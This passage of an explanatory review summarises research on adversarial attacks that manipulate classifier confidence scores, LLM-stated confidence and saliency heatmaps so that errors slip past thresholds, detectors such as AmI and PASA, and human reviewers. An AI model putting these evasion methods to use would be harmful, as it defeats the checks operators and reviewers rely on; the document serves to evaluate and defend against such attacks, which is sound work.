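Obadinma and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the calibration error that the maximum miscalibration attack can cause. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. The wrong answers, a share 1 − q of the total, can each reach a score of 1, which leaves a gap of 1 between confidence and correctness. The right answers, a share q, need a score of at least 1/K to keep their label, so their gap is at most 1 − 1/K. The limit is therefore 1 − q/K, or 0.991 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The attack reached 0.606 because the researchers limited the number of attempts per image.

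The ECE is a poor guide to the damage in the column for raised scores. It even improved in four of the six rows, so an operator who watched only the ECE might conclude that the system had got better. Those four classifiers' average confidence had been below their accuracy, and for three of them, raising the scores brought the two closer together. The fourth, the vision transformer on traffic signs, ended up slightly further above its accuracy than it had been below it. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average score rose from 0.916 to 0.996. Since 11.9% of the answers were wrong, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.96, even if every right answer scored 1. A threshold of 0.9 would let most of these errors through.

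Lowering a score takes less effort than raising it. When scores started near 90%, the attack on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 needed 8.5 queries on average to lower them by ten points and 36.5 to raise them by ten. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The shape of softmax partly explains the difference. With two classes, lowering a score from 90% to 80% requires narrowing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires widening the gap by 2.4. An attacker with few attempts will therefore find it easier to fill the review queue with low-scoring answers than to keep errors out of it.

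Software that looks for adversarial inputs also had more trouble with these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tried three detectors, one of which separated altered from clean CIFAR-100 pictures perfectly when a black-box attack tried to change the label. When the attack only raised the scores, the same detector got 52% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. It still got 94% against the white-box version of the score-raising attack, and white-box attacks on the traffic signs remained easy to detect. Heatmaps didn't help in the paper's examples, because the Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. That isn't surprising when the label is the same and the object is still there.

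### When errors outrank right answers

A confidence threshold works as long as errors tend to score lower than right answers, whatever the exact numbers. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked this ranking by raising the scores of errors and lowering those of right answers. In one example, EfficientNet, a common image classifier, labels a picture of a tank "tank" with a high score and mislabels a picture of binoculars "tank" with a low score. The attack leaves both labels unchanged but gives the binoculars the higher score.

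The damage over a whole test set is measured by the error rate among the answers an operator would accept if they took only those scoring above a cut-off. This rate is averaged over every possible cut-off, from accepting almost nothing to accepting everything. If the score were unrelated to whether answers are correct, the average would equal the classifier's overall error rate.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an overall error rate of 24%, the average was 7% before the attack. A black-box attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.005, a little over one step on the scale from 0 to 255, raised it to 44%, worse than the 24% expected from picking answers at random. With white-box access it reached 56%, close to the 58% that results if every wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than every right one. The black-box attack affected four other networks less, and at 0.005 their scores were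 still slightly better than chance. When the limit on pixel changes was ten times larger, all four were worse than chance. ResNet-50 was probably affected most because the attackers had worked out the alterations on substitute networks of the same design.

In the white-box attack on EfficientNet, with a limit of 0.005 per pixel, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong, according to the graph's caption. If so, a reviewer who trusted only the top scores would have accepted mostly errors. In the paper's introduction, the result is instead that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The caption's version is at least possible, since about 22% of this classifier's answers are errors and the attack ranks them as the most confident.

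Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess them well. This is a serious obstacle for someone who intercepts thousands of unfamiliar pictures. It matters less for an opponent who knows what the pictures show, such as the opponent's own vehicles. An attacker may also not care which answers are right. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt raises the model's confidence for every approval and lowers it for every refusal.

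### Do ensembles and other methods hold up better?

Softmax is only the simplest way to get a confidence score. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, averages their outputs, and can treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a Bayesian calculation, runs one network many times with random units switched off and can use the spread of its outputs in the same way. Either method might make an attack harder, because one perturbation has to change many sets of outputs at once.

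Ensembles and dropout gave some protection in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests. Under the black-box attack with a limit of 0.005, the average error rate for an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks rose from 6% to 28%, compared with 44% for the single network. It rose to only 18% when the attacker's substitute networks had other designs. Larger ensembles were more resilient. Dropout helped less. MobileNetV2's error rate reached 21% with dropout and 24% without it, and running the network 30 times was no better than running it 10 times. Against the stronger white-box attacks, dropout did about as badly as plain softmax.

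Ledda and colleagues found the opposite ranking, which they say surprised them. They found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested and Monte Carlo dropout the most robust. The variance in predictions started at similar levels, but the strongest attacks reduced it to about 0.000001 among the ensemble's members, while it stayed near 0.0001 with dropout built in during training.

Galil and El-Yaniv checked whether wrong answers still ranked below right ones in confidence, while Ledda and colleagues mainly recorded how small the estimated uncertainty became. An attack that divided every picture's uncertainty by a thousand would appear very effective on the second measure but leave the ranking unchanged. The first study also used pictures from 1,000 classes, and the second used ten. Ledda and colleagues note that their ensembles had only five members and that larger ones might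 resist better, which fits what Galil and El-Yaniv found. A buyer can't assume from either study that an ensemble will protect the review queue.

Combining different designs isn't a full solution either. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet and a vision transformer, then tested the pair on pictures altered to lower the transformer's score. The pair's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with a black-box attack and to 0.637 with a white-box one. In the white-box case the ECE was only 0.048, but on these figures the pair's accuracy must have dropped below 0.7, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Alterations that kept the transformer's label had changed the pair's label for many pictures.

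Out-of-distribution detectors try to flag pictures unlike the training data. Zeng and colleagues, whose rejection rates appear in the previous section, attacked one called DUE. Before the attack, DUE classified a photographed digit 4 as an aeroplane with only about 50% confidence. The attack raised the confidence above 90% without changing the label. With a review threshold of 0.9, a human would have checked the picture before the attack but not after it. This example is not typical, since DUE still rejected most of the digits under attack. Zeng and colleagues also tested a plain ensemble, which rejected just 53% of the digits before any attack and roughly 40% after a weak one.

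Ledda and colleagues tested detection on a mixture of 600 pictures from familiar classes and 900 from unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates picked out the unfamiliar pictures. As the attack on those pictures grew stronger, the order reversed, and the system began to reject familiar pictures first. An operator relying on these estimates would then send the wrong cases to human reviewers.

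Some networks learn directly which cases to refuse, as SelectiveNet does with an extra output. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version of SelectiveNet that accepted 77.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack raised its error rate on accepted pictures from 0.67% to 8.29%, while the classifier's error rate on all pictures was 6.46%. Multiplying 0.778 by 8.29% gives 6.45%, so almost none of the errors were among the refused pictures, which an operator would pass to a human.

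### Confidence that a language model states in words

Many commercial language models don't show users the probabilities behind their answers. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which gives a reply such as "B, 80%". This number is part of the generated text, so an attacker who can influence the text may be able to influence the number.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks can lower the confidence a model states, mainly using Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 with medical and general questions. They made small changes to the wording, such as synonyms and typing errors, and selected those that lowered the stated confidence. They report reductions in average confidence of up to 30%, and found the usual defences mostly ineffective or harmful. Typical reductions were smaller. Across 24 combinations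 of model, question set and prompt style, a synonym attack lowered average confidence by 5.8 points, and an attack that randomly replaced, swapped or removed words lowered it by 7.6 points.

The cases where the confidence hardly moved are more worrying for a reviewer, because the stated number gives little warning that an answer has changed. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about medical questions, the random word changes lowered its average stated confidence only from 96.6% to 94.8%, yet they made 24% of its correct answers wrong. Across all 24 combinations, the same attack made an average of 42% of the correct answers wrong.

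The prompt style made a large difference. Asking for a confidence score at every reasoning step gave lower and less stable scores. With that prompt, GPT-3.5's average confidence on one set of general questions fell from 85.5% to 66.9%. A drop that large could at least prompt a reviewer to look again, but it could also fill the review queue with correct answers.

Obadinma and Zhu also report that in some settings every initially correct answer changed. In one of these, with Llama-3-8B, the percentages are consistent with only seven correct answers out of 200, so the result is weak evidence of how often a competent model would change its correct answers.

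All these attacks tried to lower the stated confidence. An attacker who wants an error to escape review needs a wrong answer with high stated confidence, which the experiments didn't try to produce. The experiments also used only text, on models from 2024 or earlier. A vision-language model also takes images, which gives an attacker a second input to alter, so a buyer can't use these figures to predict its stated confidence under attack.

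## What does an unmanipulated heatmap show when the classifier is fooled?

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a tank to make the classifier return "truck" but doesn't try to make the heatmap look plausible. This is the easiest case for the reviewer, so if a heatmap can serve as a warning sign at all, it should do so here.

### The same map for a right and a wrong label

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, used three standard attacks to make VGG16, a convolutional network, misclassify ImageNet photographs. They drew one heatmap for the label the network gave to the clean photograph and another for the wrong label it gave to the altered version. The two heatmaps looked the same with every heatmap method except one they designed themselves.

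Gu and Tresp argue that a heatmap meant to explain a decision should change when the decision does, though they acknowledge that one could call it an advantage that the map still finds the object. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a compatible argument in *Rethinking Robustness*, that one should expect similar heatmaps only for inputs that get similar outputs from the network. Whatever a heatmap is for, a reviewer can't use it to tell which label is wrong if it highlights the vehicle in both cases.

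The linear tank classifier is an extreme case because its gradient map shows only the size of the pixels' weights, so the map is the same for the clean tank and the altered one that the classifier calls a truck. In a deep network, the gradient varies from picture to picture, so the maps can differ, but people may not notice the difference.

Gu and Tresp's explanation is that the logits of different classes draw on many of the same pixels. An ordinary heatmap shows which pixels contribute to one class's logit, but the label depends on the difference between logits. In the invented example below, each logit is the sum of contributions from three regions of the picture.

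| Region | "Tank" logit, clean picture | "Truck" logit, altered picture | "Tank" logit, altered picture | "Truck" minus "tank", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Tracks | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Background | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |

The reviewer would see a heatmap of the first column for the clean picture and of the second column for the altered one. Both maps are brightest on the hull and faint on the background. But the background supplies more than half of the lead that makes the classifier choose "truck", and only the last column shows this.

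Gu and Tresp's method starts from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network and gives crisp outlines. It computes one map for each of two classes, scales the maps to the same total, subtracts one from the other and keeps the positive values. For a picture of a sheepdog, the resulting map marked the head when the label was right, and the background and parts of the body when it was wrong. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Grad-CAM, and warns that a map built from a single logit can miss the regions where a perturbation has raised the logit of a wrong class.

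Gu and Tresp based their finding that the other maps looked the same on their own inspection of example pictures, and they assume an attacker who doesn't know about their method. To use a difference map, a reviewer would also have to choose the second class, which is easy when there are only two but requires guessing the correct one when there are a thousand.

### Maps that move

Other researchers have seen heatmaps change under attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, blanked out one pixel at a time and recorded how far the classifier's output dropped. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting maps differed visibly between clean and altered pictures. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) cites a study in which the region highlighted by a gradient-based map shifted consistently in every model under attack. But *Impact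 of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (2024) reports that two numerical measures of heatmap quality hardly changed under attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy.

These studies used different heatmap methods, attacks and pictures, so their results can't be combined into a single rate at which attacks shift the highlighted area. They also compare maps of the same picture before and after the attack, but a reviewer has only the second map. If the colours have moved from a tank's turret to its tracks, that map looks just like one for a correct answer that happened to depend on the tracks. A single map looks suspicious only if the colours fall somewhere odd, such as the sky. Even then, the reviewer would need to know how often that happens with correct answers, since classifiers sometimes use the background to reach them.

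### What a program can find in a map

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, nevertheless built a detector that used heatmaps. They attacked a classifier to produce altered pictures, then computed the input gradient of each clean and altered picture as its heatmap. They trained a second network to tell clean pictures from altered ones, using each picture stacked with its heatmap as the input. On ten ImageNet classes, this detector recognised 92% of clean pictures and 90% of those altered with the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, both figures were at least 99% for all four attacks in the main comparison.

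On ImageNet, the detector flagged 90% of altered pictures and 8% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 11. That is far better than anyone has achieved by reading these maps by eye. Most of its alarms could still be false if few pictures are altered. With 100 altered pictures among 10,000, it would flag 90 of them and 792 clean ones. Its accuracy also depended on the strength of the attack. After training on the largest perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, it scored 0.60 on the smallest, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing on an even mix of altered and clean pictures.

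The detector received the picture as well as the heatmap, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the heatmap contributed. A simpler detector that Zhang and colleagues trained only on the outputs of the classifier's first layer also caught 99.0% of altered pictures.

This result is compatible with Gu and Tresp's because a program works on the numbers behind the map, and some information is lost when software turns them into colours. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so if an attack doubled every value, the reviewer would see the same picture, while a program could detect the change. Gu and Tresp found differences of this kind between guided backpropagation maps for different objects in the same photograph. The maps had zeros in almost all the same places, but the average value of one was sometimes as much as 80% below that of the other, and rescaling hid this.

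A program can also detect differences too faint to see by adding them up across the whole map. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. Suppose an attack raises their average by 0.05 standard deviations, too little to notice at any one pixel. If the values were independent, their average would normally vary by only 1/224 of a standard deviation, so the shift would be about 11 times the normal variation. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the true ratio would be lower, but a program can still detect far smaller differences than an eye can.

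Yang and colleagues built a detector from their maps using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. This spread was usually larger for altered pictures. However, the test did poorly when the attacker pushed a picture well past the decision boundary to get a high confidence score, and those are the errors that pass a confidence threshold. To catch them, Yang and colleagues had to compute separate maps for units in the network's middle layers and combine their spreads. An operator who wants this protection should therefore run the detector and show reviewers its alarm, because they can't get the same information from the heatmap on the screen.

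### Attacks in a known place

Heatmaps are hard to check against the true cause of an error, because normally nobody knows which pixels caused it. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) solved this by limiting each attack to a known region of the image. They divided crops of 112 of their own photographs into regions by colour and altered one region at a time until Inception v3, another convolutional network, returned "wolf spider". In one case they changed only one blossom in a picture of flowers. They knew which region had caused the wrong label in each of their 608 successful attacks.

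They then compared the attacked region C with the set of pixels P that a heatmap method ranked highest, using the Jaccard index:

J = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

If the attacked region and the highlighted area each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the index is 500/1,500, or 0.33. For each attack, Göpfert and colleagues calculated the index for 20 sizes of highlighted area and ranked the three methods at each size from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

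| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
| Plain gradient | 2.58 |

All three methods recovered a substantial part of the attacked region and did clearly better than choosing pixels at random, so a heatmap can point to the cause of an adversarial error. They also marked pixels outside the attacked region, which Göpfert and colleagues expected because the rest of the picture still contributes to the label. The ranks don't measure how large the overlap was, and the set-up may have suited LIME, which highlights patches of similar pixels much like the attacked regions.

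A reviewer wouldn't know from the heatmap that anyone had attacked the highlighted region. If the classifier labels a highlighted blossom "wolf spider", the reviewer can spot the error because the label is absurd, but "truck" for a highlighted ship's hull would look plausible.

### Why a visible patch lights up

An adversarial patch covers only a small area, so each of its pixels needs a large effect. In the linear example, the attacker had to lower the score s by 5 to make the classifier label the tank a truck with 95% confidence. A perturbation spread over all 10,000 pixels does this by lowering each pixel's contribution by 0.0005. A patch of 1,000 pixels has to lower each contribution by 0.005, which is as much as a typical pixel contributed before the attack (a weight of 0.01 times a brightness of 0.5).

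On a coarse map the contrast is even clearer. If one divides the picture into ten blocks of 1,000 pixels, the spread-out perturbation moves each block's total by 0.5, while the patch moves a single block by 5. That block stands out on a map of contributions. (It wouldn't stand out on a gradient map of this classifier, because the weights haven't changed.)

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports the same tendency in deep networks, where attacks that someone could carry out physically concentrate attribution on a few features and so are easier to detect. The examples in *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers about 2% of a picture with small occlusions, also fit this account. Their Grad-CAM highlights often moved away from the object after ResNet-50 changed its label.

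A heatmap helps a reviewer most when it highlights an adversarial patch, though the reviewer can also see a patch without it. If the patch is on a vehicle's roof, the highlighted area will be on the vehicle too, so a reviewer who checks only whether the heatmap highlights the vehicle will see nothing wrong. An attacker may also be able to design a patch that the heatmap doesn't highlight.

### Do the colours depend on the classifier?

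Some heatmaps would look much the same if the classifier had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the heatmap after each step. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

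When Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, failed the test because it gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. But when the pixels were ranked by their signed values, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the map might therefore miss damage to the network that a numerical comparison would detect.

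Part of the bird's outline comes from the arithmetic of integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape whatever the classifier's weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map and makes maps look alike across different weights. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

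A sharp outline of a tank in the heatmap may therefore come from the photograph alone. Before treating the heatmap as evidence, a buyer should ask which method produces it and whether that method passes these tests on the product's own network.

Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. The checks compare maps of the same picture from different networks, whereas a reviewer has one fixed network and wants to know whether its answer is right. The linear tank classifier's gradient map would pass easily, because new weights give a new map, but it would be identical for the correct "tank" and the incorrect "truck".

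### Disputes over the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned whether a failed check proves that a method ignores the model. They attributed such failures to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so correct maps for a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it, and the method would fail the check. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. They still accept that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model, but they conclude that the checks may be too weak to show which method is better.

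Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation checks can favour worse maps. The usual score rewards a method when its maps before and after randomisation differ, and maps made of random noise differ almost completely. Noisy gradient methods thus score well partly because they are noisy. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones working. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both times, but the score penalises that similarity. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it ranked below both in the randomisation test.

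Researchers still use the test with this caveat. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, calls it a complementary diagnostic and cites its known shortcomings. But neither side of the dispute measured whether people can use a heatmap to tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

A detector's published accuracy usually assumes an attacker who ignores it. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that a detector can fail even when the attack is computed without it. AmI, a detector for face-recognition networks, uses interpretability methods to find important units in the network, then makes a copy in which those units count for more. It rejects a picture when the original and the copy give different labels. Carlini attacked only the original network, aiming for a wrong label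 at high confidence, and then checked whether the copy gave the same label. If it didn't, he tried another wrong label. Every attack eventually succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI caught none of the final pictures but rejected 9.9% of clean ones, so any alarm would have been false.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes part of this, reporting that AmI with different settings still works against Carlini's attack. It also finds that AmI is very sensitive to those settings, which gives little reassurance to an operator who has to choose them before knowing the attack.

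Zhang and colleagues claimed that existing methods for fooling a classifier and its detector together couldn't be applied directly to their heatmap-based detector. Yang and colleagues thought it was vulnerable to an attacker who targets both the detector and the classifier. Because the heatmap is a derivative, an attacker must compute second derivatives to control it, which makes the attack slower but still possible.

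Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such an attack on their own detector, *PASA*. It adds random noise to a picture and records how much the logits and the integrated-gradients map change. It learns the normal range from clean pictures alone. Even when attackers didn't know about the detector, its detection rate depended heavily on the attack. With settings meant to flag 1% of clean ImageNet pictures, it flagged 99.1% of pictures altered by a strong iterative attack on a ResNet, but only 3.9% of pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method with the same limit on the size of the change.

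Bhusal and colleagues then tested PASA on CIFAR-10 pictures against an attacker with full knowledge of it. The attacker had to cause a wrong label while keeping the heatmap, the logits or both close to those of the clean picture. All the attacks changed the label every time. The table gives the probability that PASA scores an altered picture as more suspicious than a clean one; random guessing would give 0.5.

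| What the attacker imitates | PASA's score | Computing time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.065 s |
| The clean picture's heatmap | 0.75 | 26.21 s |
| The clean picture's logits | 0.76 | 0.32 s |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 s |

A score of 0.69 is still better than guessing. When the attacker imitated only the heatmap, the clean and adapted maps overlapped by 43% on average, and Bhusal and colleagues think PASA can still use the remaining difference. That difference may be too small to help a human reviewer. In their example, a picture of a truck, the ordinary attack changed the heatmap noticeably, while the adapted attack produced one similar to that of the unaltered picture. The extra computing time would delay an attacker who has to alter live video frame by frame, but would hardly matter to one who prepares a single picture in advance.

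## Can an attacker choose what the heatmap shows?

An attacker who expects a person or a program to check the heatmap can manipulate it too. Bhusal and colleagues did this to test their own detector, altering a picture of a truck so that its heatmap stayed much like the original. Other researchers have even chosen which pixels the heatmap highlights. An attacker's control depends mostly on whether they have access to the picture, the model's outputs or internals, or the model itself before deployment.

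### Same label, different heatmap

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered pictures too slightly for people to notice and kept the predicted label, but got very different heatmaps. They didn't aim for any particular map, only for one far from the original. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) and made the software reproduce a map of their choice. An attacker with this aim looks for an altered picture x̃ that makes the following sum small:

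L = ‖h(x̃) − m‖² + γ ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

Here h is the heatmap, m the map the attacker wants, f the classifier's outputs and x the original picture. The first term shrinks as the heatmap approaches m, and the second stays small if the outputs hardly change. The number γ sets how much the second term counts. Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the sum by gradient descent on the picture, which requires white-box access.

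Two inputs are enough to show how a map can change when the output doesn't. Suppose that the logit for "tank" is the larger of two numbers, a for the turret and b for the tracks:

f = max(a, b)

At a = 1.00 and b = 1.01, the output is 1.01. A small change to b would change the output and a small change to a would not, so a gradient map highlights only b. At a = 1.01 and b = 1.00, the output is still 1.01, but the map highlights only a. Changing each input by 0.01 has moved the highlight from the tracks to the turret.

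Integrated gradients jump in the same way. On the straight path from a baseline of (0, 0) to the first point, b is always larger than a, so b receives the whole 1.01. On the path to the second point, a receives it. A method like LIME, which switches inputs off altogether, changes little between the two points. Its four test cases (both inputs on, only a, only b, neither) give outputs of 1.01, 1.00, 1.01 and 0 at the first point. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives a weight of 0.50 to a and 0.51 to b. At the second point, the weights are 0.51 for a and 0.50 for b.

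Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to curvature. In the toy case, the points where f equals 1.01 form a line with a right-angled corner. The gradient is always perpendicular to this line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. For a picture, the points with equal output form a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker can move along this surface without changing the output, and the more sharply it bends, the further the gradient turns with each step. On a circular arc of radius R, a step of length d turns the gradient by d/R radians. A step of 0.0157 therefore turns it by 90 degrees if R is 0.01, but by less than a tenth of a degree if R is 10.

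The steps open to an attacker are also longer than they look, since a change of 0.02 at each of 10,000 pixels moves the picture a distance of 2. A surface doesn't have to bend very sharply for the gradient to turn a long way over that distance. (Designers can try to flatten the bends, a defence that a later section takes up.)

Both maps in the toy case are correct by the heatmap method's own definition, because the output depends only on the tracks near the first point and only on the turret near the second. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) similarly object that the perturbations in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments may have added stronger evidence for the same label elsewhere in the picture. In that case, the new map correctly shows that the classifier now relies on that evidence. A changed heatmap therefore doesn't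 prove that the heatmap method failed. It does show that an attacker can choose which part of the picture a reviewer looks at, and knowing that the map is technically correct doesn't help the reviewer.

### Doing it without the model's internals

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) shows that an attacker can also steer a heatmap with black-box access. Its algorithm, AttaXAI, submits many slightly different versions of a picture and uses the returned scores and heatmaps to estimate which changes bring the map closer to the target. The quantity it minimises has the same two parts as the sum above. For each of four combinations of network and image set, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of pictures and tried to give one picture the heatmap of the other, using five heatmap methods. The labels stayed the same throughout, and in the examples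 they show, the final map looks like the other picture's.

The attack is slow. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per picture, which would take nearly 14 hours at one query a second. Each query must also return both the heatmap and the full list of class scores. They consider this realistic because many applications now include explanations, but an operator who shows heatmaps only to cleared staff wouldn't give outsiders that access. Using more queries also makes the change to the picture more visible. For a VGG16 network on ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the remaining error in the heatmap by about a third, but the measured change to the picture more than tripled.

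Plain gradient maps were the easiest to manipulate. Guided backpropagation was the hardest in most settings, and Vitrack Tamam and colleagues call it the most robust of the five methods. A buyer shouldn't choose it for that reason alone, because it also failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. A map that depends little on the model is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but it also gives the reviewer less information.

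*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a more recent attack that takes one step instead of a repeated search. The attacker finds the class that the classifier ranks second for a picture, takes another picture from that class, and faintly blends the pixels its heatmap marks as most important into the first picture. This requires access to the system's predictions and heatmaps. The attack disrupts the first picture's heatmap, but the attacker doesn't choose what the new one shows.

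Pesce and colleagues add up how much each value in the map changes and express the total as a percentage of the original map's total. They also run a comparison with random noise. The table shows results for the heatmap method DeepLIFT SHAP, using the faintest blend they tested and a fifth of the second picture's positively credited pixels.

| Classifier | Change in heatmap, attack | Change in heatmap, noise | Change in confidence, attack | Change in confidence, noise |
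|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 points | 0.62 points |
| Vision transformer | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 points | 0.29 points |

On the vision transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, the attack changed it only slightly more than noise did, and when the attack used 1% of the pixels, noise changed the map more (15.1% against 11.5%). Random noise hardly changes a classifier's confidence, but here it changed over 40% of the heatmap. So a reviewer who sees an odd map on a grainy picture may be seeing the effect of the grain. A large percentage change also might not look different to a person, since a fine speckle that shifts by one pixel everywhere would count as a large change.

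Since the label stays correct in all these attacks, the harm depends on how the reviewer uses the map. A reviewer may overrule a correct label because the map highlights the wrong area. Pesce and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts the correct diagnosis but infers the cause of the disease from the falsified map and prescribes the wrong treatment.

### A wrong label with a plausible heatmap

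A joint attack is worse for the reviewer, because the label is wrong and the heatmap gives no hint of it. The best-known version comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues whose heatmap detector appears in the previous section.) Within a fixed budget for changing the picture, their attack minimises

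ℓ(f(x̃), t) + λ ‖h(x̃) − m‖²

where the first term measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label t, and the second how far the heatmap is from the chosen map m. For m they mostly took the heatmap of the unaltered picture. They assumed white-box access to the classifier and to the heatmap method.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each network, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and chose a random wrong label as the target for each photograph. They tested four heatmap methods: the input gradient; CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM; MASK, which looks for the smallest part of the picture whose removal lowers the score; and RTS, a second network trained to draw heatmaps directly. Depending on the network and heatmap method, 96% to 100% of the attacks produced the wrong label, with an average confidence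 of at least 0.98, so a confidence threshold would have stopped hardly any of them.

To compare maps, Zhang and colleagues used the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap that Göpfert and colleagues used for attacked regions. Two of the methods gave these results on ResNet-50:

| Heatmap method | Attack | Difference from clean map | Overlap with clean map |
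|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| MASK | Joint | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| RTS | Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| RTS | Joint | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible at an overlap of 0.5, and the average overlap exceeded that for all four methods. This threshold, which they borrowed from object detection, is lenient. Two highlighted areas of equal size reach it when they share two thirds of their pixels, so a third of each area can lie elsewhere. They judged by eye that nobody could tell the maps apart, but they didn't ask reviewers.

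Zhang and colleagues also describe the maps from ordinary attacks as easy to recognise, whereas Gu and Tresp found that such maps looked the same as the clean ones. The low overlaps in the table support Zhang and colleagues, at least for MASK and RTS. If a system behaves more as Gu and Tresp describe, an attacker doesn't need a joint attack.

An attacker can also push the heatmap towards an arbitrary shape. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues targeted a random label and a map of a randomly placed rectangle or circle. They got the label in at least 99% of attempts. With CAM, the final map differed from the requested shape by only 0.04 per pixel and from the clean map by 0.50, so the attacker could choose the map almost freely. With the input gradient, the map differed from the requested shape by 0.10 and from the clean map by 0.16, so it moved towards the request but stayed fairly close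 to the original.

A test on skin lesions is closer to real use. It targeted a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of lesions into seven diagnoses. The joint attack kept the overlap above 0.62 for all four heatmap methods. Here too, one map can fit several labels, because the heatmap should highlight the lesion whatever the diagnosis.

### Why the label and the map come apart

Zhang and colleagues attribute their success to the heatmap not fully reflecting how the classifier works. Each heatmap method describes only one aspect of what the network does, so an attacker has to keep only that aspect unchanged.

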